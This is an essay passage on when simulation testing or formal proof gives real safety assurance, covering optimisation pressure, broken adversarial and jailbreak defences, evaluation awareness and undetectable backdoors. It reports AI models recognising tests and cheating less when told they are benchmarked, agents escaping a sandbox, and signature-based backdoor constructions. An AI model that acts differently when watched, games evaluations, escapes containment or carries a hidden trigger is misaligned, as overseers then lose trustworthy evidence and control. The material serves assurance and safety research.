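Other teams have since worked on more widely used processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers the whole behaviour of a Linux program compiled for x86, the type of processor used in most servers and many personal computers. He describes x86 as notably harder to model than RISC-V. One reason he gives for working on compiled programs is that the proof then doesn't rely on a bug-free compiler, which is a reasonable precaution given the compiler bugs found with Csmith.

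### Properties that no single run can violate

Both methods work well for memory errors because a single run can expose one. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) prove a different kind of property. Their AI system verified libsignal, the library behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for AArch64, the type of processor in most phones. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read earlier messages.

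A fuzzer can't check this by watching for crashes, because if the library lacked forward secrecy, every message would still arrive and every run would look normal. A tester can try known attacks, but if they fail, that is evidence only about those attacks. A proof has to cover every attacker that the model allows. For specifications like this, comparing a proof with random runs would tell us little, because random runs hardly test the property.

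Chaudhuri and colleagues' proofs apply to the library's code as it stands, an advantage over Bak and Tran, who had to add a rounding step to make their proof possible. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

### Testing a program after the proof

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that already had a proof in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. This is the opposite order from Anthropic's test. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. The bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs to run.

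The proof covered zlib and assumed that the runtime was correct. The fuzzer ran both together, as a user would, so it also tested code the proof didn't cover. Proofs about whole compiled programs, such as Leip's, narrow this gap by including the supporting code, but they still assume that the processor and operating system work correctly. A developer who already has a proof can still test those with little effort by fuzzing on the real machine for a few days.

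## Judging whether the assurance holds under optimisation pressure

In the comparisons above, nobody was working against the tester. The simulated intruder kept flying straight whatever the drone did, and Csmith generated its programs without using information about the compilers. In practice, developers search through many designs for one that passes, attackers search for inputs that make a system fail, and a capable AI system may work out that it is in a test. Each of these puts optimisation pressure on the assurance, meaning a search that favours whatever passes the check or breaks the system.

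### Keeping the winner among many designs

Suppose the specification allows a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n bound, a single design needs about 30,000 clean runs for 95 per cent confidence. Now suppose the developer runs that test on a million designs and keeps one that passes. If all of them were just over the limit, about 50,000 would pass. Even if every design failed about once in 2,200 runs, roughly one of the million would pass by luck, and the developer would report a failure probability less than a quarter of the real one.

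A longer test solves this. An unacceptable design passes n runs with a probability of at most (1 − 1/10,000)^n, so the chance that any of a million unacceptable designs passes is at most a million times that. To keep this chance at 5 per cent, the developer solves

1,000,000 × (1 − 1/10,000)^n = 0.05

which gives about 168,000 runs, less than six times as many as for one design. The developer can use the same 168,000 test cases for every design, because the sum is valid even if the designs tend to fail on the same cases.

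| Designs tried | Clean runs the winner needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 1 million | 168,000 |
| 1 billion | 237,000 |
| 10^100 | 2.3 million |

In blind selection, the developer fixes the list of designs before drawing the test cases. Each tenfold increase in the number of designs then adds only about 23,000 runs.

A proof needs no allowance for the number of designs tried, because a sound verifier never passes a design that is unsafe in the world model, however many it checks. This also applies when the verifier calculates the failure probability exactly and compares it with the limit. The search may still favour designs that exploit errors in the world model, which a proof can't detect.

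### When the search can see the tests

The calculation changes if the designs can depend on the test cases. In the extreme case, a program with access to all 168,000 test patterns for the valve controller can produce a controller that looks up the right answer for each of them and does anything at all on the other 99.98 per cent of patterns. Passing every test is then no evidence that the controller works on the untested patterns.

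Most searches receive less information than that, and the number of runs needed depends on how much they receive. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 designs in turn, all tested on the same cases. If it is told only whether each design failed, and it stops at the first success, the order of its proposals is fixed, because it proposes each new design only after all the earlier ones have failed. There are still only 1,000 possible winners, so 99,000 runs are enough. But if the program receives a score with 1,024 possible values after each test, the second design could be any of 1,024, the third any of about a million, and the thousandth any of about 2^9,990. The same calculation shows that covering all of these takes about 69 million runs. This is a worst case, since few searches make full use of every score.

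Dwork and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in *The Reusable Holdout* (2015). They generated 10,000 data points with 10,000 random features each and labelled every point by coin toss, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. They then imitated an analyst who chooses features partly by checking them against the test data. With 500 features, the classifier appeared to be right more than 63 per cent of the time on that test data. Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the test data. If the results on the training data and the test data roughly agree, the program returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the test result with random noise added. The analyst then learns too little about individual test cases to fit the classifier to them.

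A simpler remedy for a developer with a simulator is to draw new test cases once the design is final. If the design fails and the developer changes it, the next test needs new cases too. A search that makes 1,000 attempts this way again needs 99,000 runs without a failure for the winning design, however much each failed test informs the next design. Fixed benchmarks don't offer this protection, because they reuse the same questions, which a program or its developers can learn.

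### Inputs chosen after the test

New test cases don't protect against someone who chooses the inputs once the system is in use. The valve controller's bad pattern has a probability of 2^−30 under uniform sampling, but an attacker who knows the pattern and can set the sensors can cause the failure every time.

Let P be the distribution that the tester sampled and Q the distribution in use. If no input is more than c times as likely under Q as under P, then

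failure probability under Q ≤ c × failure probability under P

When restarts produced the bad pattern once in a thousand runs, c was about a million. For the attacker, c is 2^30 and the bound rises to 1. If the universal claim is true, however, no input fails, so the failure probability is zero under every distribution, including one that an attacker chooses after reading the proof.

This resistance to optimisation pressure comes from what the claim covers, so a proof alone doesn't provide it. Someone could correctly prove that the flawed valve controller has a failure probability below one in a billion when all patterns are equally likely, and the attacker would still succeed on the first attempt. A proved bound under one fixed distribution is no better against an attacker than a sampled bound of the same size.

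The worst-case claim gives partial protection. It covers an attacker as long as the model allows for every choice the attacker can make. If the attacker controls only the ten operator switches, the failure probability per run is at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. But an attacker who can keep trying the bad setting has a 50 per cent chance of causing at least one failure within about 727,000 attempts, which take 12 minutes at a thousand per second. A regulator who accepts such a bound therefore also needs to limit the number of attempts.

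The attacker first has to find the bad input. With a copy of the valve controller and a computer that tries a million patterns per second, this takes about nine minutes on average. A tester can run the same search beforehand, and if a determined search finds no bad input, that is better evidence than the same number of random runs without a failure. How much better depends on whether later attackers search more skilfully than the tester did.

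### Defences that passed their tests

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, with a small change that makes a neural network misclassify it. Random changes of the same size rarely have this effect, so random testing doesn't reveal the problem. Researchers have proposed many defences over the years and have usually tested them by attacking them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. It excluded defences with certificates, which are proofs that no permitted change to the input can alter the answer. Seven of the nine worked by spoiling the gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output and which standard attacks use to choose their changes. New attacks that worked around this defeated six of the seven completely and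 the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more defences, even though their designers had already tried attacks tailored to them.

The pattern continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

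Some tested defences do last. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated during training, was one of the two defences found in 2018 not to depend on spoiled gradients. Stronger attacks have since reduced its measured accuracy by only a few percentage points, and the best tested defences still use it. Attack-based testing therefore doesn't always fail, but its result depends heavily on how well the tester attacks, and in many cases the designers of a defence attacked it badly.

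### What a certificate costs

Randomised smoothing is a widely used way to get certificates for large image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies all of them and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

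R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99 per cent, R is about 0.58.

The system can't calculate p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a large sample of noisy copies, at a stated confidence level. The certificate therefore combines a proof with sampling. It holds against an attacker because the defender draws the noise. The attacker can choose the image but can't change the noise distribution, and the theorem covers every image within distance R. Sampling can therefore contribute to assurance against an attacker who can't influence the distribution being sampled.

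Certification lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images against changes smaller than 0.5. The same system classified 67 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 76 per cent for an ordinary network of the same design.

The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, when the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. In 2024, a very large, adversarially trained network from Bartoldson and colleagues correctly classified about 94 per cent of unaltered images, and about 74 per cent under a standard set of strong attacks. That same year, a network that De Palma and colleagues trained to allow certificates correctly classified about 53 per cent of unaltered images, and about 35 per cent had certified correct answers.

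The 74 per cent is only an upper bound on the adversarially trained network's robustness. A stronger attack could reduce it, so the true figure could be close to 74 per cent or far below it. No attack within the limit can reduce the 35 per cent. A developer who expects ordinary users and occasional mischief would probably choose the adversarially trained network. Where one successful attack is enough to do great harm, the guaranteed 35 per cent may be worth more, although a system that misclassifies almost half of all ordinary images is useless for most purposes.

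### Systems that recognise a test

A test without failures bounds the failure probability in use only if the system behaves the same way in use as it did in the test. Suppose the valve controller has another input that is on during every test and off in the plant. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the developer knows that the controller is probably safe when this input is on, but neither these runs nor more like them show what happens when it is off.

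Capable AI models can find such signs without anyone adding them. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. Anthropic has some evidence on this from audits in which an investigator uses tools to read a model's internal states and a judge scores each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures and objects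 that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on whether a model cheats less when told it is being benchmarked. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that gave it the opportunity, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The author calls the work very tentative. Still, a tester who gave Fable 5.2 only the labelled prompt would have underestimated its cheating rate without the label by a factor of about five, and more runs with the same prompt would not have corrected the error.

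Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use. So a bad test result doesn't always mean that a system is dangerous in use, and hiding that it is being tested may matter less than hiding what the test measures.

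Suppose a system recognises 96 per cent of test runs as tests and always behaves well when it does. If it completes 30,000 runs without a failure, only the 1,200 it did not recognise are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Even this weaker bound requires the tester to know what share of the runs went unrecognised, and it holds only if those runs resemble real use in every other respect.

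A proof can avoid the problem by allowing any sign of a test to be either present or absent. If the proof covers both settings of the valve controller's extra input, its result holds whichever setting the controller receives. Likewise, a neural network that controls the tank's drain below 80 litres can't make the tank overflow, even if it recognises every test perfectly.

Nobody can yet produce an exhaustive proof about a large language model itself. The practical alternative is to prove something about the simpler code around it, such as the rule that opens the drain. Kang and Kim make this point about sandboxes, which are isolated environments that block forbidden actions. Engineers who use a sandbox do not have to show anything about the program inside, but they do have to show that every way out passes through the sandbox's checks. They can verify this completely if they can list all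 the ways out.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The tester may not be able to see the signs that distinguish a test from real use. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious developer can hide a trigger that nobody else can feasibly find. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a network that decides on loans. The bank tests the network on past applicants and finds it accurate, but the company has built in a backdoor. A tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, guarantees approval, and the company can sell this guarantee to applicants.

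"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a backdoor built from digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't feasibly forge one. The backdoored network treats part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the two networks differ, even with the full code. The construction works for any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

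No form of simulation avoids this problem. Common signature schemes are designed so that a forgery takes about 2^128 steps, or some 10^22 years at a billion steps per second, while the owner of the key needs only one attempt. Steering the search doesn't help, because an almost correct signature looks no different from a random one.

A sound verifier can't prove that the backdoor never works, because valid signatures exist. It probably can't produce a counterexample either, since that would mean forging a signature. The result is therefore undecided, so a bank that accepts only proved networks would reject this one, even though it would pass every test.

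A second construction hides the backdoor from people who inspect the network. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the hidden-layer weights are random and only the output layer is trained. The attacker draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to any input reverses the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers rely on for protection against quantum computers. The attacker can use the prescribed algorithm and the customer's own data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

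The theorem also implies that even if an honest training method of this kind produces networks whose answers no small change to the input can reverse, an efficient and sound verifier must fail to prove this for nearly all of them. The verifier never succeeds on a backdoored network, because the claim is false there. If it succeeded on more than a tiny fraction of honest networks, anyone could use it to tell the two kinds apart efficiently, which the theorem rules out. This result applies to the typical networks a training method produces, unlike the earlier hardness results, which concern the worst networks anyone could construct.

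Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying robustness, but they prove the second construction only for simple networks with random hidden weights and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training of those weights. The argument also assumes the verifier sees only the finished network. An honest supplier could train a network in a way that produces a proof along with it, but no supplier could provide a valid proof for a backdoored network. Customers are therefore better off demanding a proof from the supplier than trying to find one afterwards.

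Customers can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one that gives the same answers and doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Adding noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, guarantees protection whatever the network contains, but only against input changes much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to stop those may ruin the network's accuracy. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser and other colleagues proved that a customer can remove backdoors without finding them when the correct answers follow a simple enough rule, for example one close to a linear function. This guarantee depends on a fact about the task, which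 the attacker can't change.

### The argument that only proof withstands a capable adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro base their case for proof on this kind of pressure. They expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks) to break into systems and crack codes at least as well as the best human hackers. If no proof of a system's safety exists, they argue, malicious AI will very probably find and exploit the system's weaknesses, but no AI can do what is provably impossible. Because a machine can check a proof with little computation, people could even accept one written by an AI they don't trust. Tegmark and Omohundro also distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one that people have very good reason to believe is safe.

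Recent events support the claim about weaknesses. The defences that failed in 2025 had good test results. In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated.

The inference from "no proof exists" to "an adversary will find a weakness" is weaker. Cryptography is a partial counterexample. Digital signatures have withstood decades of attacks by people with strong reasons to break them, though their security rests on assumptions that certain problems are hard, not on a proof that no attack exists. A weakness that takes 10^22 years to find does no harm, even if nobody can prove that it won't be found sooner. But cryptographers design these systems so that any successful attack would also solve a famous hard problem, which others have tried to solve for decades without success. Few AI systems have comparable evidence that attacks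 are hard to find.

A proof can move optimisation pressure to whatever the specification leaves out. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, which they consider easy to specify. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in doesn't violate the specification. They also mention that for 15 years the code protecting American nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was 00000000. A proof that nobody could launch a missile without the code would have been correct throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

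Certified image classifiers have the same gap. In *Breaking Certified Defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein altered images by more than the certificates covered, but in ways that looked natural to people, such as a smooth shift in colour or shading. The classifiers gave wrong answers and issued strong certificates for them. The theorem behind the certificates still held, because it guaranteed only that images close to the altered one would get the same wrong answer.

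Selection among designs can cause this without any attacker. Suppose a developer has a million drain controllers for the tank, each with a proof that the tank never overflows. One in a thousand works faster by slamming the drain open and shut, which cracks the pipe within a year. A controller chosen at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of this fault, but the fastest controller almost certainly has it, because slamming the drain is what makes a controller fast. The proofs don't rule out the fault because they show only that the water level stays below 100 litres.

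Engineering rules are especially vulnerable to optimisation pressure. Bridges that follow the design codes rarely fall down, partly because the engineers who apply the codes want the bridge to stand and notice when something looks wrong. A program searching for a bridge that meets every rule but still collapses might well find one. So a proof that an untrusted AI's design follows the rules is weaker than it sounds. For a stronger assurance, the specification would have to define collapse and rule it out for every load and every way of building the bridge that the model allows.

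A requirement that rules out a whole class of attacks is harder to write and prove, but it leaves an attacker fewer options. If a program is proven never to write outside its own memory, an attacker can still use a stolen password, but a whole class of attacks becomes impossible however skilled the attacker becomes. A patch made after a failed test stops the attacks the tester found and perhaps some similar ones. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" are hard to specify, and propose starting with narrower ones, such as those for computer security, where people can say more exactly what must never happen.

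## Accounting for errors in the shared world model

A specification can only rule out dangers that the world model contains. Suppose the chemical plant has a 31st sensor, which is on whenever a maintenance crew is working with the pipe open beyond the valve. While that sensor is on, opening the valve is dangerous whatever the other 30 sensors show. The engineers who built the world model didn't know about this sensor, so the model leaves it out and the controller doesn't read it.

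The developer has fixed the bad pattern, so the controller now handles all 2^30 patterns in the model correctly. A billion simulated runs will finish without failures and an exhaustive proof will succeed, and both results are correct for the model. In the plant, however, the crew is at work during 2 per cent of runs. The controller opens the valve in half of all runs, whether or not the crew is there, so one run in a hundred puts the crew in danger.

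More simulation or proof won't reveal the problem. Steered simulation can only make events in the model more frequent, and the proof already covers every case in the model. But in 300 trial runs of the real plant, with only water in the pipes, there would be a 95 per cent chance of the valve opening at the wrong moment at least once.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a real accident of this kind. A robotaxi's model of its surroundings could not represent a pedestrian trapped under the car, so the car drove on and dragged the person.

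### A bound with two terms

For each real run, consider the run that the model would produce in the same circumstances. If the real run causes harm, there are two possibilities. Either the model's run is a failure too, or the model's run is clean and the harm came about through something the model gets wrong. Let p be the failure probability in the model, and let h be the chance of harm through something the model gets wrong. Then

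harm per run ≤ p + h

For the repaired valve controller, p is zero and h is 1 per cent. Failures due to wrong probabilities in the model also count towards h. For example, if the model makes restarts rarer than they are, h includes the additional failures during restarts.

Simulation and proof both provide information only about p. After 3 million clean runs, p is below about 1 in a million with 95 per cent confidence. A proof of the universal claim lowers that bound to zero, which reduces the total bound, p + h, by a fraction p/(p + h). The table shows this fraction for different values of h.

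| h | Bound after 3 million clean runs | Bound after a proof | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.0001 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 11 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 91% |

The value of the proof therefore depends on the quality of the model. If h is 1 per cent, halving h lowers the bound about 5,000 times as much as proving the system safe in the existing model. If h is 1 in 10 million, the proof removes most of the remaining bound.

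The table assumes that real runs resemble the sampled ones. Against an attacker, a proof may help far more than the table suggests, but the attacker can also look for situations that the model gets wrong, which raises h.

It is hard to show that h is small. By the 3/n rule, a developer who relies only on real runs needs 30 million of them without harm to show that h is below 1 in 10 million. Those runs would also show that the total probability of harm is below 1 in 10 million, so the developer wouldn't need the simulation or the proof for that purpose. Anyone who claims a very small h with less experience has to rely on other evidence, such as well-tested physical laws, separate tests of each component or wide safety margins. The case for a small h is usually strongest for software, because manufacturers design processors to follow a published specification, although the processor models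 behind the library proofs also have limits.

### The objection that a proof is only about the model

The philosopher James Fetzer made a general form of this argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He accepted that people can prove things about an algorithm, or about a program on an abstract machine that obeys stated axioms. But a program running on a real computer is a physical process, and only observation can show whether the computer obeys the axioms. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

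For the bound, this means that nobody can prove h is zero, which is true and applies equally to simulation. But it leaves open whether h is 1 per cent or 1 in 10 million, and a developer's choice between more simulation and a proof depends on that.

Hatfield-Dodds, who objects that a world model only moves the problem, suggests an alternative in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Researchers should list their worries and ask directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem, instead of arguing that a model is accurate enough to support a proof. This might well have worked at the chemical plant, because someone who asks who could get hurt when the valve opens may think of the maintenance crew. But such a list wouldn't have revealed the one bad pattern among 2^30, so it complements a proof rather than replaces it.

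Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that this is about a thousand years of microbiology away, since biologists don't yet know what much of our genetic material does. For a model of the whole human body, h would be so large that a proof would add almost nothing.

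A narrower version of the proposal avoids having to model most of the biology. The proof shows only that the machine can't make any sequence outside an approved list, and a model of the machine's electronics and software could be good enough for that. The people who approve the list still have to judge whether everything on it is harmless, and the proof doesn't help them do so.

### How search finds the model's errors

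The chance h also depends on the design, so a search among designs can raise it. Suppose a typical valve controller opens the valve on only 10 per cent of runs. Since the crew is at work during 2 per cent of runs, the controller's h is 0.2 per cent. The developer then searches for the controller with the highest output in the model. This controller opens the valve on every pattern that the model treats as safe, which is half of them. Its h is 1 per cent, which makes it five times as dangerous as the typical controller, even though both have a valid proof of safety.

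Search can also favor a design because it benefits from an error in the model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call this model exploitation and illustrate it with an agent in a maze. The agent's learned model lets it pass through a wall, so it plans to reach the goal in three steps instead of seven. The plan is the best one in the model but fails in the real maze.

Many recent experiments on this problem come from robotics, where the world model is often a neural network that predicts video of what a robot's cameras will see after each action. Developers use the predicted video to train a policy, the program that chooses the robot's actions, while another program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The video can look convincing and still be wrong. For example, an object may jump into the gripper before the gripper touches it, and the policy then earns a reward for a grasp that would fail in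 reality.

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in an ordinary model of this kind and in a corrected one. They corrected the model by comparing its predictions with recorded runs in which the robot took the same actions. On four tasks with a real robot, training in the ordinary model raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, and training in the corrected model raised it by 20.

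*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares an existing method, which treats the learned model as a normal simulator, with a new method that tries to limit the damage from the model's errors. The new method starts some of the imagined runs from recorded states close to the difficult part of the task. Once the policy has improved, the new method also uses it to collect more real runs, then updates the model with them. On one robot arm, the existing method raised the success rate from 15.5 to 18.9 per cent, while the new method raised it to 28.9 per cent. On another arm, the existing method raised the rate from 51.1 to 64.5 per cent, and the new method raised it to 80 per cent.

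Reducing the reward for doubtful runs also seems to help. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to rate how unreliable each piece of imagined video is, and lowered the policy's reward accordingly. On a simulated benchmark, their policy had an average success rate of 63.7 per cent, compared with 56.8 and 60.9 per cent for two methods without this reduction. On a real robot, it succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, against 29 for the better of the other two methods, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

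These results show that errors in a model reduce how much a policy gains from practising in it. They are only indirect evidence that training steers policies towards the errors, because random errors would also reduce the gain. Practice in an imperfect model often still helps. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained in seven learned models all did better than the starting policy on two tasks, though not as well as policies trained in the benchmark's own simulator. But a policy that succeeds more often on average can still have a few new and serious failures, which matter most for safety.

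In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned model of a video game. The agent learned to exploit errors in the model by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from firing. It survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 steps of an agent that moved at random. Making the model's predictions more random made its errors harder to exploit. An agent trained that way survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

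If a developer had tested the first agent in the same model, it would have passed almost perfectly, and the result would have been misleading. A correct proof about the agent's behaviour in that model would have been equally misleading.

### How much a small error can matter

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that some opportunity for exploitation nearly always exists. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

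J(π) > J(π′) in the world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

The theorem applies to models with finitely many states and actions when the developer can vary the policy continuously. Unless the order of policies by reward is the same in the model and the world, or all policies earn the same reward in one of them, some policy earns more than another in the model but less in the world. This remains true if the developer considers only policies close to the best. The theorem doesn't show that a search will find such a pair, or that choosing the wrong policy will have serious consequences.

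The same paper also gives an upper limit on the size of this mistake. Let δ be the largest error that the model makes in the probability of what happens next, for any state and action. Let H be the effective number of steps that the developer plans ahead, and let the reward per step be between 0 and 1. If the model rates one policy above another by more than about δ × H², the other policy cannot be better in the world by more than about δ × H². If δ is 1 in 10,000, this limit is 0.01 when the developer plans 10 steps ahead and 1 when the developer plans 100 steps ahead.

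This fits some of the experimental results. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a task in which predicted and actual rewards differed little over 30 test episodes, so the policy was probably not exploiting the model. The paper says this is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR+*, divided the job of packaging a phone into four stages and let the policy practise each stage separately, so that errors had less time to build up. The success rate on the whole job rose from 30 to 75 per cent.

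A similar argument gives a limit on h. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most δ at each step, one can pair the real run with a run of the model so that the two go separate ways at any given step with a probability of at most δ. Over T steps, they separate with a probability of at most T × δ. As long as they stay together, any harm in the real run is also a failure in the model. Therefore

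h ≤ T × δ

A search can't get around this limit, because δ is the largest error for any state and action, including those that only an unusual design would reach. But for runs of 100 steps, an h of 1 in 10 million requires a δ of 1 in a billion, and no set of recorded runs can establish so small a δ for every state. The limit also holds only if the model's states include everything that matters for the specification, which the valve model's states do not.

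### Proofs that cover many possible models

Some kinds of model error affect simulation and proof to different degrees. A proof can cover a set of models, and it then holds if any model in the set is right. For example, the tank proof holds for every pattern of inflow that stays between 0 and 5 litres per second.

The same approach works for probabilities. In the earlier example of a plant in a warning state, a restart of the pump led to failure with a probability of 1 per cent per minute and left the warning in place with 9 per cent. Suppose the engineers are unsure of these figures but are confident that they never exceed 2 and 10 per cent. The probability x that the warning ends in failure is then at most the solution of

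x = 0.02 + 0.10x

which is about 2.2 per cent. This limit holds for every combination of values in the range, even if they change from minute to minute. A simulation would again need a rule for choosing the values.

Covering a set of models also makes it harder for a design to pass only because of a mistake in one of them, since it will fail in a model that doesn't share the mistake.

Critics of guaranteed safe AI argue that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could use. They add that even with such rules, nobody could measure a human body or brain precisely enough to predict what will happen to it. At best, they expect guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

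Defenders reply that a model doesn't have to be precise as long as it is correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49, and a proof based on it holds in both cases. They also think a proof that covers only a short period can be enough. A system could run until its proof expires, then switch to a safe mode unless a new proof is ready.

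For viruses, defenders suggest a cautious rule that doesn't require simulating a whole body. Researchers would check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve a sequence only if no pair could let the virus in. The defenders accept that this rule would also block some useful gene therapies.

The reply works when the uncertainty is about the value of something in the model, but not when the model leaves something out. If a virus could enter cells by a route that biologists haven't discovered, the virus would pass under the rule, just as a controller that endangers the crew passed under the valve model. A modeller who knows about the 31st sensor can let it be on or off at any time, and the attempt to prove the controller safe will then fail and reveal the danger. But the modeller has to know that the sensor exists to do this, however cautious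 the rest of the model is.

Despite these arguments, the two sides partly agree about where the approach is useful. Its defenders recommend it for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but they don't expect it to make chatbots safe, because nobody can formally define a safe conversation. Critics accept that formal methods help find errors in software. The two sides mainly disagree about how many of the serious risks from AI involve systems that people understand well enough to model.

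### Stating the assumptions and watching them

A proof also makes it easier to see what could go wrong. A proof checker accepts a conclusion only if it follows from the stated premises, so the tank proof has to include the premise that the inflow never exceeds 5 litres per second. In a simulator, the same assumption may be a number in the code that nobody has checked for years. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and argue that theirs at least lets others examine them.

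People have to supply a proof's premises, but they don't have to write them clearly. For the valve controller, one premise is that the 30 sensors determine whether opening the valve is dangerous. A maintenance engineer would probably object if they read that sentence. But if the model contains only a long table of dangerous patterns, the premise is only implicit in the choice of columns, and a reader could easily miss it.

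Once an assumption is explicit, engineers can monitor it while the system runs. Suppose a flow meter shuts the tank's inlet when the inflow goes above 5 litres per second. In the worst case, the inflow jumps to 12 litres per second when the tank holds just under 85 litres and the drain is closed. The level is just under 97 litres after one second. The drain then opens, and the level is just under 99 litres after two seconds and passes 100 during the third. If the meter shuts the inlet within two seconds, the tank won't overflow even though the assumption was false.

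A developer who has only tested a system can install the same meter, but the proof shows which quantities to measure and how much time there is to respond. With either method, developers won't know to monitor a danger that nobody has thought of.

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners, advises pilots to climb or descend and calculates the result on the assumption that they start to follow the advice within five seconds. Katz and colleagues report that in simulations it reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft have it and both crews respond. The assumption that pilots follow the advice failed over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, when one crew followed an air traffic controller's contradictory instruction and the two aircraft collided.

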